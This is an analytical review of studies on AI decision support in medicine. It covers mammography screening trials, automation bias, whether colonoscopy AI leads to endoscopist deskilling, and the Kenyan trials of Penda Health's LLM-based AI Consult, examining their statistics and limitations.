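AI errors were far more common in the experiments than they are in a screening programme. In the Dratsch experiment, the AI's suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. In the eye-tracking experiment, 40 of the 60 mammograms showed cancer, and the AI missed it in 14. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that figures from a simulated system like the one Dratsch and colleagues used cannot be applied directly to practice.

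A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In earlier studies of the Transpara version used in MASAI, the score was 10 for at least 87% of cancers found at screening and for 45% of interval cancers. These rates can be applied to 1,000 women in MASAI's control group:

- Radiologists found 5.0 cancers without AI. Up to 13% of these, or 0.65, would have had a lower score. If a low score made radiologists miss 45% of them, the proportional loss in the eye-tracking experiment, they would lose about 0.3 cancers.
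- Radiologists missed 1.76 cancers that appeared before the next screening. Of these, 45%, or 0.8, would have had a score of 10.

Radiologists would make up for the loss if they caught a little over a third of those 0.8 cancers. Screening could therefore improve even if they were misled as easily as in the experiment. The loss is probably overstated, because mammograms scored 8 or 9 could also have marks, but some of the 0.8 may show nothing that a radiologist could recognise. Newer software should make a net gain more likely. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a later version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, though the share of interval cancers given that score barely changed.

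AI also redirects radiologists' attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists reading with AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms in the study and that their reading time did not change significantly with AI. Looking where the AI points does harm if the cancer is elsewhere, but in screening it helps much more often because the cancer is usually where the AI points.

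MASAI's designers relied on this effect. Among women with a score of 10, one in 14 had a cancer found at screening, compared with about one in 5,000 of those scoring 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists who knew the score to be more willing to recall high-risk women and less willing to recall low-risk ones. They wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", the same tendency that misled the radiologists in the experiments.

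PRAIM offers weak evidence that a "normal" tag may make radiologists less vigilant. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on untagged ones without an alert, although normal mammograms may be quicker to read anyway. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. The difference of 16 could reflect lower vigilance, or radiologists may have moved odd-looking mammograms to their usual software. Even if radiologists missed all 16 because of the tag, that is few compared with the 204 cancers found after alerts.

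The experiments also tested people individually, whereas in a screening programme others can catch their mistakes. For 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI, and the software did not show its results to the other, so a wrong tag could mislead at most one of them.

MASAI offered less protection against false reassurance from the AI, because it removed the second radiologist for the 92% of women to whom the AI might give it. The interval cancer results suggest that any losses among these women were small or were offset by gains elsewhere, but they don't show which.

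AI can help without influencing the radiologists' first readings. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a mammogram to the consensus conference by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement worked better than conventional double reading. Some of the gains in other programmes may likewise come from adding an independent reading rather than from better judgment by the radiologists.

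The programmes also differ in what the reader sees first. In PRAIM, the alert came after the radiologist's own assessment, and in MASAI the marks came after a first look. But both programmes showed reassuring information in advance, as a "normal" tag or a low score. The eye-tracking experiment suggests that false reassurance is harder to resist than a false alarm, so hiding the tag until after the reading would probably be safer. But this would also undo much of the benefit, because radiologists save time by knowing in advance which mammograms they can read more quickly.

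### Individual judgment in the trials

MASAI measured the women's outcomes well, but it did not record radiologists' initial assessments, so their RAIR and RSR are unknown. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the marks.

Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate stayed the same. But that rate only measures false alarms, and a radiologist who dismissed a cancer because of its low score would not add one. A general reluctance to recall low-scoring women might even lower the rate, since it would also spare healthy women a recall. The later interval cancer results are better evidence about automation bias, but they combine the cancers that radiologists missed because of the AI with those they found because of it.

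The radiologists were also more experienced than many who will use such software. Of MASAI's 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. The trial had almost no radiologists like the least experienced group in the Dratsch experiment, which did worst when the suggestions were wrong. Trainees may use AI differently. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who became more or less confident without changing their rating mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. This is a poor reason to become more or less confident, because residents can defer to the AI without looking at the mammogram again.

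The software's error rate may differ between clinics. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in England, without letting it affect care, they found that they needed to adjust its threshold for suspicion to the new data (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). Radiologists who had learned to trust low scores at one threshold might not notice that low scores had become less reliable.

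How radiologists use AI may change with time. PRAIM took place while radiologists were still learning to use the software, and Lång and colleagues warn that good results could themselves encourage over-reliance. MASAI would have had difficulty detecting whether working with AI made radiologists better or worse at reading alone, because the same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide whether to use AI. Any such change would have shifted the control group's results as well, so comparing the two groups would have hidden it.

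## AI assistance during colonoscopy and performance without it

Working with AI might change how well clinicians perform without it. MASAI could not detect such a change, and most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual performance measure is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later bowel cancers.

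### Marks on live video

The software analyses the video in real time and draws a box on the monitor around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. A colonoscopy produces about 50,000 frames, at 25 to 30 per second, and a polyp may be recognisable in only a few of them. The endoscopist has seconds to decide whether a mark deserves a closer look before the camera moves past it. If she stops, she can rinse the spot and approach it from another angle. She is also steering the tube throughout. *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze* (2026), an ethnographic study, describes how endoscopists use the same instrument to inflate the bowel, wash it and take samples.

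Endoscopists don't record an initial assessment, because the software marks possible polyps on images they are seeing for the first time. Their reports list the polyps they found, but not whether they noticed each one before the software marked it. Researchers therefore can't calculate RAIR or RSR from these reports, and have to compare detection rates across many patients or study the task outside the clinic.

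### How endoscopists weighed the AI's opinion in 2022

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) used the second approach in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. They showed 21 endoscopists from five countries 504 short clips from real colonoscopies. Each clip contained one growth that the software had already found and marked with a box, and the endoscopists had to say whether it was an adenoma, working at their own pace. The experiment therefore tested classification, not detection.

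In the first session, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence. At least two weeks later, they saw the same clips with the AI's on-screen diagnosis, which could change from frame to frame. They diagnosed each growth again and rated how confident the AI seemed.

Endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with AI. Reverberi and colleagues concluded that endoscopists with AI outperformed both endoscopists alone and the AI alone, but the comparison with the AI alone depends on the scoring. The AI's accuracy was 84.9% excluding the clips on which endoscopists found its output unclear, and 72.9% under stricter scoring that counted those clips as errors. When an algorithm interpreted the output instead, accuracy under the stricter scoring was 79.3%. The stricter scoring gives the fairer comparison because the endoscopists' 80.2% also counts their "uncertain" answers as errors, and their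 lead over the 79.3% figure is only 0.9 percentage points.

The AI's advice had more influence when it was right. Right advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by 1.85. This difference may overstate how well participants judged the advice, because the session with AI always came second. Any improvement from viewing the cases again would add to the apparent gain from right advice and hide some of the harm from wrong advice.

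The confidence ratings provide better evidence. The last two columns of the table cover growths where the endoscopist's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| Confidence | Endoscopist right without AI | AI right | Switched to the AI's answer, by own confidence | Switched, by the AI's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64.4% | 66.7% | 70.3% | 27.8% |
| Low | 68.5% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
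| High | 80.6% | 86.3% | 66.8% | 82.7% |
| Very high | 85.3% | 90.9% | 59.8% | 88.8% |

The endoscopists could tell to some extent when the AI was likely to be right, and they acted on that judgement. The software did not explain its diagnoses, but they could see whether its label stayed the same from frame to frame and how often it displayed no prediction. Reverberi and colleagues compare this to noticing a colleague's hesitation. The dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues had no such cue.

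The AI's apparent confidence was only moderately informative. Its metacognitive sensitivity, calculated from the pooled counts, was about 0.63, compared with about 0.60 for the endoscopists' own confidence, where 0.5 is chance. Yet whether endoscopists switched their diagnosis depended far more on how confident the AI seemed than on how confident they had been, so they seem to have relied mostly on system-monitoring. However, they rated the AI's confidence in the same session as they gave their final diagnosis, weeks after rating their own, so some may have called the AI confident because they had decided to agree with it.

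Experts, who had at least five years of experience, gained less from AI advice than non-experts and were more easily misled when it was wrong. Reverberi and colleagues think caution explains this, since experts were more willing to accept an incorrect diagnosis of adenoma than to risk leaving an adenoma behind.

### Detection without AI in four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection AI with those done without it in the three months after. The centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The comparison excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more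 than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction of AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex and for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

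Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made endoscopists less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They add that this could distort randomised trials of the software, which raised detection by 8.1 points in a meta-analysis of 20 trials. If endoscopists in such trials do worse than usual on the colonoscopies without AI, the trials would overstate the AI's benefit.

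The last row of the table shows that detection with the AI on was also lower than before its introduction, though this difference was not significant after adjustment. A change that affected every colonoscopy after the introduction, such as different patients, could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. The study had no centres without AI over the same months, so it cannot separate such a change from an effect of the software.

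### Other explanations for the drop

**Caseload.** Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022 freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that fatigue or lack of time could explain the drop in detection rate. But some of the extra colonoscopies may have replaced screening ones, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. The researchers had no data on inspection times, which would have helped to show whether endoscopists were hurrying.

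Patients in the later period were slightly younger (a median age of 59, against 62), which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. The analysis adjusted for both, but it sorted age into only two groups, split at 60. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients, so patients from the waiting list could have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

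Staff turnover cannot explain the drop in adenoma detection, because the study included only endoscopists who worked in both periods. But much of the drop came from the five women, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell by 2.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If detection rates had stayed the same, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the later period, and about 26 of those would have been the women's patients. An effect of AI on endoscopists in general would not obviously be so concentrated.

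The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of results that are unusually high by chance to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it could explain the fall at all four only if rates in the earlier period were unusually high at every centre.

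Osmani also doubts that clinicians with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents.

### Later evidence from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the proportion of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

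| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced group's results are harder to interpret because they were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

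The two studies can both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is temporary. The Norwegian trial's measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so the trial would have missed the effect if AI mainly makes endoscopists less attentive to tiny polyps.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation because its endoscopists used AI in some rooms and not in others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one centre. Detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists with high initial detection rates continued to improve. However, ordinary learning over three years could have offset some loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that the team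 included developers of the software.

In the Japanese data, endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, conclude that the marks may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributes the gap to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients, since the cancers averaged about 2 cm and AI mainly helps with small growths. The gap in high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, nearly disappears when we count lesions in groups of equal size (79 without AI and 72 with it). The difference in cancers deserves another study, but it is weak evidence about whether endoscopists lose skill.

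AI might even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six endoscopists.

### From lost skill to worse checking

Losing unaided skill would matter when the software fails or is unavailable. It could also matter while the software is running, according to an argument with three premises:

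1. To check the AI, an endoscopist needs an independent assessment of what is on the screen.
2. To assess it well, she needs practice.
3. Routine use of AI reduces that practice.

If all three are true, routine use will make endoscopists worse at catching the AI's errors.

Whether an endoscopist needs to make an independent assessment depends on the type of error the AI makes. If it marks harmless tissue, she only has to judge the marked spot, but she will find a polyp it missed only if she is searching independently. The lung-scan experiment supports this premise, since novices who based their diagnosis on the AI's advice had no separate opinion to compare it with. Participants in Reverberi and colleagues' study could, however, partly judge the AI by how steady its label was, so some checking is possible without a full independent assessment, though not for a polyp the AI never marked.

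There is good evidence that people need practice to learn detection skills. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates rose after more than 140 supervised colonoscopies. It is less clear whether experts need regular practice to keep those skills. Budzyń and colleagues point to aviation, where heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills, but the experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no significant loss after months of using AI.

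The evidence that AI reduces endoscopists' practice is indirect. An endoscopist using AI still watches the whole video and has to recognise and remove polyps, so she loses practice only to the extent that she searches less. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' gaze travelled a shorter distance when they used AI. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that clinicians may redirect the attention they save to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel, and would then gain practice at those tasks instead.

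The Polish study gives little support to the argument as a whole, even if AI did cause the drop. The endoscopists did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, only 18% fewer than before. That small a reduction in unaided practice could hardly erode decades of skill in three months. A change in attention is a more plausible explanation and might be easier to reverse.

None of these studies tested the conclusion, because none measured whether endoscopists became worse at rejecting false marks or noticing polyps the AI missed. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same endoscopists would work for periods with and without AI. Such a trial could test the conclusion if the endoscopists also reviewed videos with known AI errors at the end of each period.

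Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. Separate tracking would show whether performance without AI is declining. The case for scheduled practice is weaker, because the Polish endoscopists already worked without AI in nearly half of their colonoscopies after its introduction. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

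## AI alerts in Kenyan primary care records

AI Consult, a tool in the electronic records of a Kenyan clinic network, uses an LLM to check the findings and decisions that clinicians write down for errors. This reverses the roles in AI-assisted colonoscopy, where the software marks a spot and the endoscopist judges it.

The network, Penda Health, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, non-physicians who can diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of study and a year of supervised practice. Two large studies in these clinics measured how AI Consult affected clinicians' decisions and patients' health.

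### From a button to an automatic check

Penda introduced the first version of its AI tool in February 2024. Clinicians clicked a button when they wanted advice, and GPT-4o commented on the record so far. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of visits over eight months, though the monthly share rose from 4% to 47%. In interviews, clinicians said they used it mainly for difficult or unclear cases and might skip it when a case looked familiar. Obong’o and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives to tools that give advice only on request, because overconfident clinicians will underuse them.

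In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of the visits in which clinicians asked for advice. In 62% of them, the advice led to no change in the record. The reviewers found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of those (58%). By the paper's count, clinicians followed only 22% of the beneficial advice.

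The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice to good. Beneficial advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed something and so reduced a risk in her original notes, while harmful advice could count as followed even if she changed nothing. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. Because the clinician and the LLM shared these errors, the cases don't show that the advice misled anyone.

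### One visit, step by step

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that checks every visit automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinician types the patient's complaint, vital signs and examination findings. When she leaves a field, the record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. It does the same after she enters tests, a diagnosis and medicines.
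2. The LLM returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
3. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which she can read or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she can continue.
4. After acknowledging a red alert, she can change her decision or keep it. If she changes it, the software checks the record again.

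The colours rate the clinician's work, whereas the traffic light in the second Pakistani trial rated the AI's own advice.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who had diagnosed a vomiting patient with acute bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count showed low haemoglobin and very small red cells, signs of anaemia that her diagnosis did not mention. AI Consult flagged this and suggested looking for a cause, for instance with iron studies. She then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

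The alert caught a real omission, but the final record has other problems. It lists no iron studies, so the clinician seems to have settled on the most likely cause without the suggested test. It also still lists bacterial tonsillitis, although the test for streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause, was negative.

### Triggers and thresholds

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Running the check when the clinician left a field worked better. At first, though, this caused a loop, because acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert.

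The threshold for a red alert was harder to set. If it is too low, clinicians get so many alerts that they start ignoring them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda set the threshold by writing instructions for the LLM, with examples, on when to use each colour, because it had no numerical cut-off to adjust like the one in mammography software. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early tests, missing details of the patient's history also triggered red alerts. These alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too drastically, so Penda relaxed the rule.

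The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added yellow alerts for problems that did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians were pausing in case an alert was about to appear. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because advice is of little use once the clinician has made a decision.

### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Korom and colleagues studied visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to 57 of the 106 clinicians in 15 clinics, about half in each clinic. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their counts for the two groups add up to 39,579, so the reported total is probably a typing error.

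A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They read the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, and scored four aspects of care from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after a month-long induction period.

| Type of error | Reduction during induction (95% CI) | Reduction in main period (95% CI) |
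|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentages in the table, this implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. By the panel's standard, clinicians without the tool made a meaningful treatment error in more than half of their visits.

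UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a diagnostic-excellence group at the University of California, San Francisco, warns that these high error rates and the unusual rating method may have inflated the reported benefit. A high baseline affects absolute figures, such as the projection that Penda could avoid treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year, but doesn't by itself inflate the 13% relative reduction. If many of those errors are trivial, preventing them does much less good than one would expect from the projection.

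The raters also often disagreed. Two physicians rated about a quarter of the sampled visits, and their agreement on whether there was an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to make a difference between the groups look smaller, so it cannot explain the benefit.

A bias towards fuller notes could have contributed to the measured reduction in errors. The raters saw only the record, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. If two clinicians both asked about allergies but only the one with AI Consult wrote down the answer, she would get a better rating for the same care. The largest reduction was in history errors, where one would expect this bias to have the most effect. The reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% when physicians rated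 the notes and 21.5% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM may favour notes written in response to another LLM's feedback.

Both organisations behind the study had an interest in a good result. Ten of the 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Blind rating gave some protection against bias, but the notes could still differ in ways that favoured the tool.

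### Coaching and unresolved alerts

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on alerts was the "left in red" rate, the proportion of visits in which at least one category of the record was still red at the final check. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown.

At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the alerts were having little effect. Some clinicians did not see them because the software was slow or failed to trigger. Others wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda fixed the technical faults, shadowed clinicians and adjusted the LLM's instructions, for example to stop alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take.

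The "active deployment" phase began in March. A respected colleague in each clinic coached the others, and managers explained real cases in which an alert had improved care. Clinicians were also shown their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

Coaching probably contributed to this, but we can't tell how much, because by then clinicians also had faster software and another month of practice. The evidence that coaching reduced errors is weaker. Diagnostic and treatment errors fell more in the main period than during induction, but neither difference between the periods appears to be statistically significant, based on a calculation from the published confidence intervals.

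Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate could also encourage them to write whatever clears the alert. Korom and colleagues checked whether the colours were meaningful by comparing them with the physicians' ratings.

| Colour at the final check | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
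| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

For diagnosis and treatment, a red record was much more likely to contain an error than a green one. The colour did not help predict errors for tests, so clearing a test alert is poor evidence of better care.

Unseen alerts may have contributed to two deaths. During the induction period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another assessment of the child's breathing. Alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had logged several red alerts without displaying them. The study's reviewers thought AI Consult might have prevented both deaths. But they looked only at patients for whom staff had reported harm or possible harm, so their review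 can't show how often similar alerts occur without harm following.

### The randomised trial

The ratings did not measure whether patients got better. In routine calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients seen with AI Consult said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of patients seen without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients.

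*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured outcomes more carefully. The study randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians who did not know the patient's group reviewed each reported event.

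| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation time | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool before adjustment. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

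The most likely reason for the reversal is that the groups' patients came from a different mix of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, provided 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each of two clinics, but most of the AI group's patients attend the clinic where failures are common and most of the control group's attend the other. The AI group could then have a higher overall failure rate than the control group.

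| | Failures with AI Consult | Failures without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with few failures | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Clinic with many failures | 87 of 2,900 (3%) | 60 of 1,500 (4%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,500 (2.2%) | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) |

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is fragile because the trial recorded only 196 failures, an average of about 12 per clinic and two per clinical officer.

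Physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were higher with AI Consult for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36), the completeness of the notes (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27) and the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34).

A panel assessed the safety of 1,000 outputs that had come with red alerts. It judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of their decisions justified. Clinicians had ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved advice they had followed fully or partly. The panel evidently thought that following part of the advice was often not enough.

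The panel linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, six of them deaths, to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones. The review of red alerts also did not cover errors that AI Consult failed to flag. In the earlier study, staff reported three such cases, including one in which a clinician used a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy.

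### Better ratings without better outcomes

Low statistical power could explain the lack of a significant effect on patients. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They attribute its limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed. The larger problem was the very ambitious target of halving treatment failure.

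The 2025 study found a 13% reduction in treatment errors. If such errors cause every treatment failure, and AI Consult prevents harmful errors as often as harmless ones, failures would instead fall by 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. Detecting that difference would take roughly 150,000 patients under the trial's other assumptions. For hospitalisations and deaths, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which more than 100,000 patients were needed.

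The trial's estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The abstract's claim that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is too strong, because the result is compatible with a large reduction. The result also does not show that patients benefited.

Many patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better without treatment. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection. If more than half of patients received faulty treatment, as the 2025 ratings imply, and only 2% had a treatment failure within 14 days, then at least 96% of the faulty treatments did not lead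 to one in that time. Some benefits also take longer to appear. Treating anaemia or high blood pressure may matter a great deal over several years without affecting whether a patient returns to the clinic within two weeks.

Ignored alerts must also have limited the benefit. The trial offered no incentives for using the tool, unlike the active deployment before it. Still, clinicians followed at least part of the advice in 77% of the reviewed cases. Full compliance might have produced a larger effect, but that effect would probably still have been hard to detect.

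The control group may also have learned from AI Consult. Penda's clinicians had been able to use the first version in 2024, and about half had used the second until a few days before the trial. If some of them joined the control group, they could have kept habits they had learned from the alerts, which would have made the groups more alike.

A less favourable explanation is that AI Consult improved the records more than the care. Clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes, and the trial's more specific measures of treatment showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% were correctly given antibiotics, or correctly given none, with the tool, compared with 46% without it. Rates of newly diagnosed high blood pressure were also similar (4.7% with the tool and 5.5% without it). However, the antibiotic comparison was based on small numbers, and spending on antibiotics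 fell by about 15 US cents per patient, so prescribing may have changed somewhat. A better test would compare ratings with evidence from outside the notes, such as the laboratory tests that researchers used in two Nigerian clinics.

Patients' behaviour is an imperfect outcome too. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received medicines the raters considered inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients in the first group may have been satisfied because they got the antibiotic they wanted. If the same happened in the trial, a clinician who rightly refused an antibiotic could have had more patients return with unresolved symptoms, which would count as treatment failure.

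Based on these studies, AI Consult probably improved some decisions, but by less than the ratings suggest. The trial's size alone could explain why it found no clear benefit for patients.

### Alert fatigue

AI Consult often interrupted clinicians. At the start of the 2025 study, the first check in at least one category was red in 45% of visits. By comparison, radiologists in the German screening study saw an alert for fewer than 1% of mammograms. AI Consult returned about 155,000 responses in 20,589 visits, or seven to eight per visit, though most required no action from the clinician.

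Frequent alerts are easier to accept if most of them are useful. Errors were far more common in these records than cancer is in screening mammograms, so AI Consult could interrupt often without being wrong most of the time. The trial panel judged 92% of the outputs with red alerts to be safe and appropriate, which supports this. However, advice can be appropriate without being important enough to interrupt a consultation. In 54% of the visits where the diagnosis was still red at the final check, the physician raters found no meaningful diagnostic error. Some of these alerts may have been unnecessary, or the raters may have been too lenient.

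One clinician complained that prescribing an injection triggered a red alert even after they had documented that the patient was vomiting everything. Another complained that the recommendations kept changing. Most feedback was positive, but clinicians rated only 12.5% of the responses.

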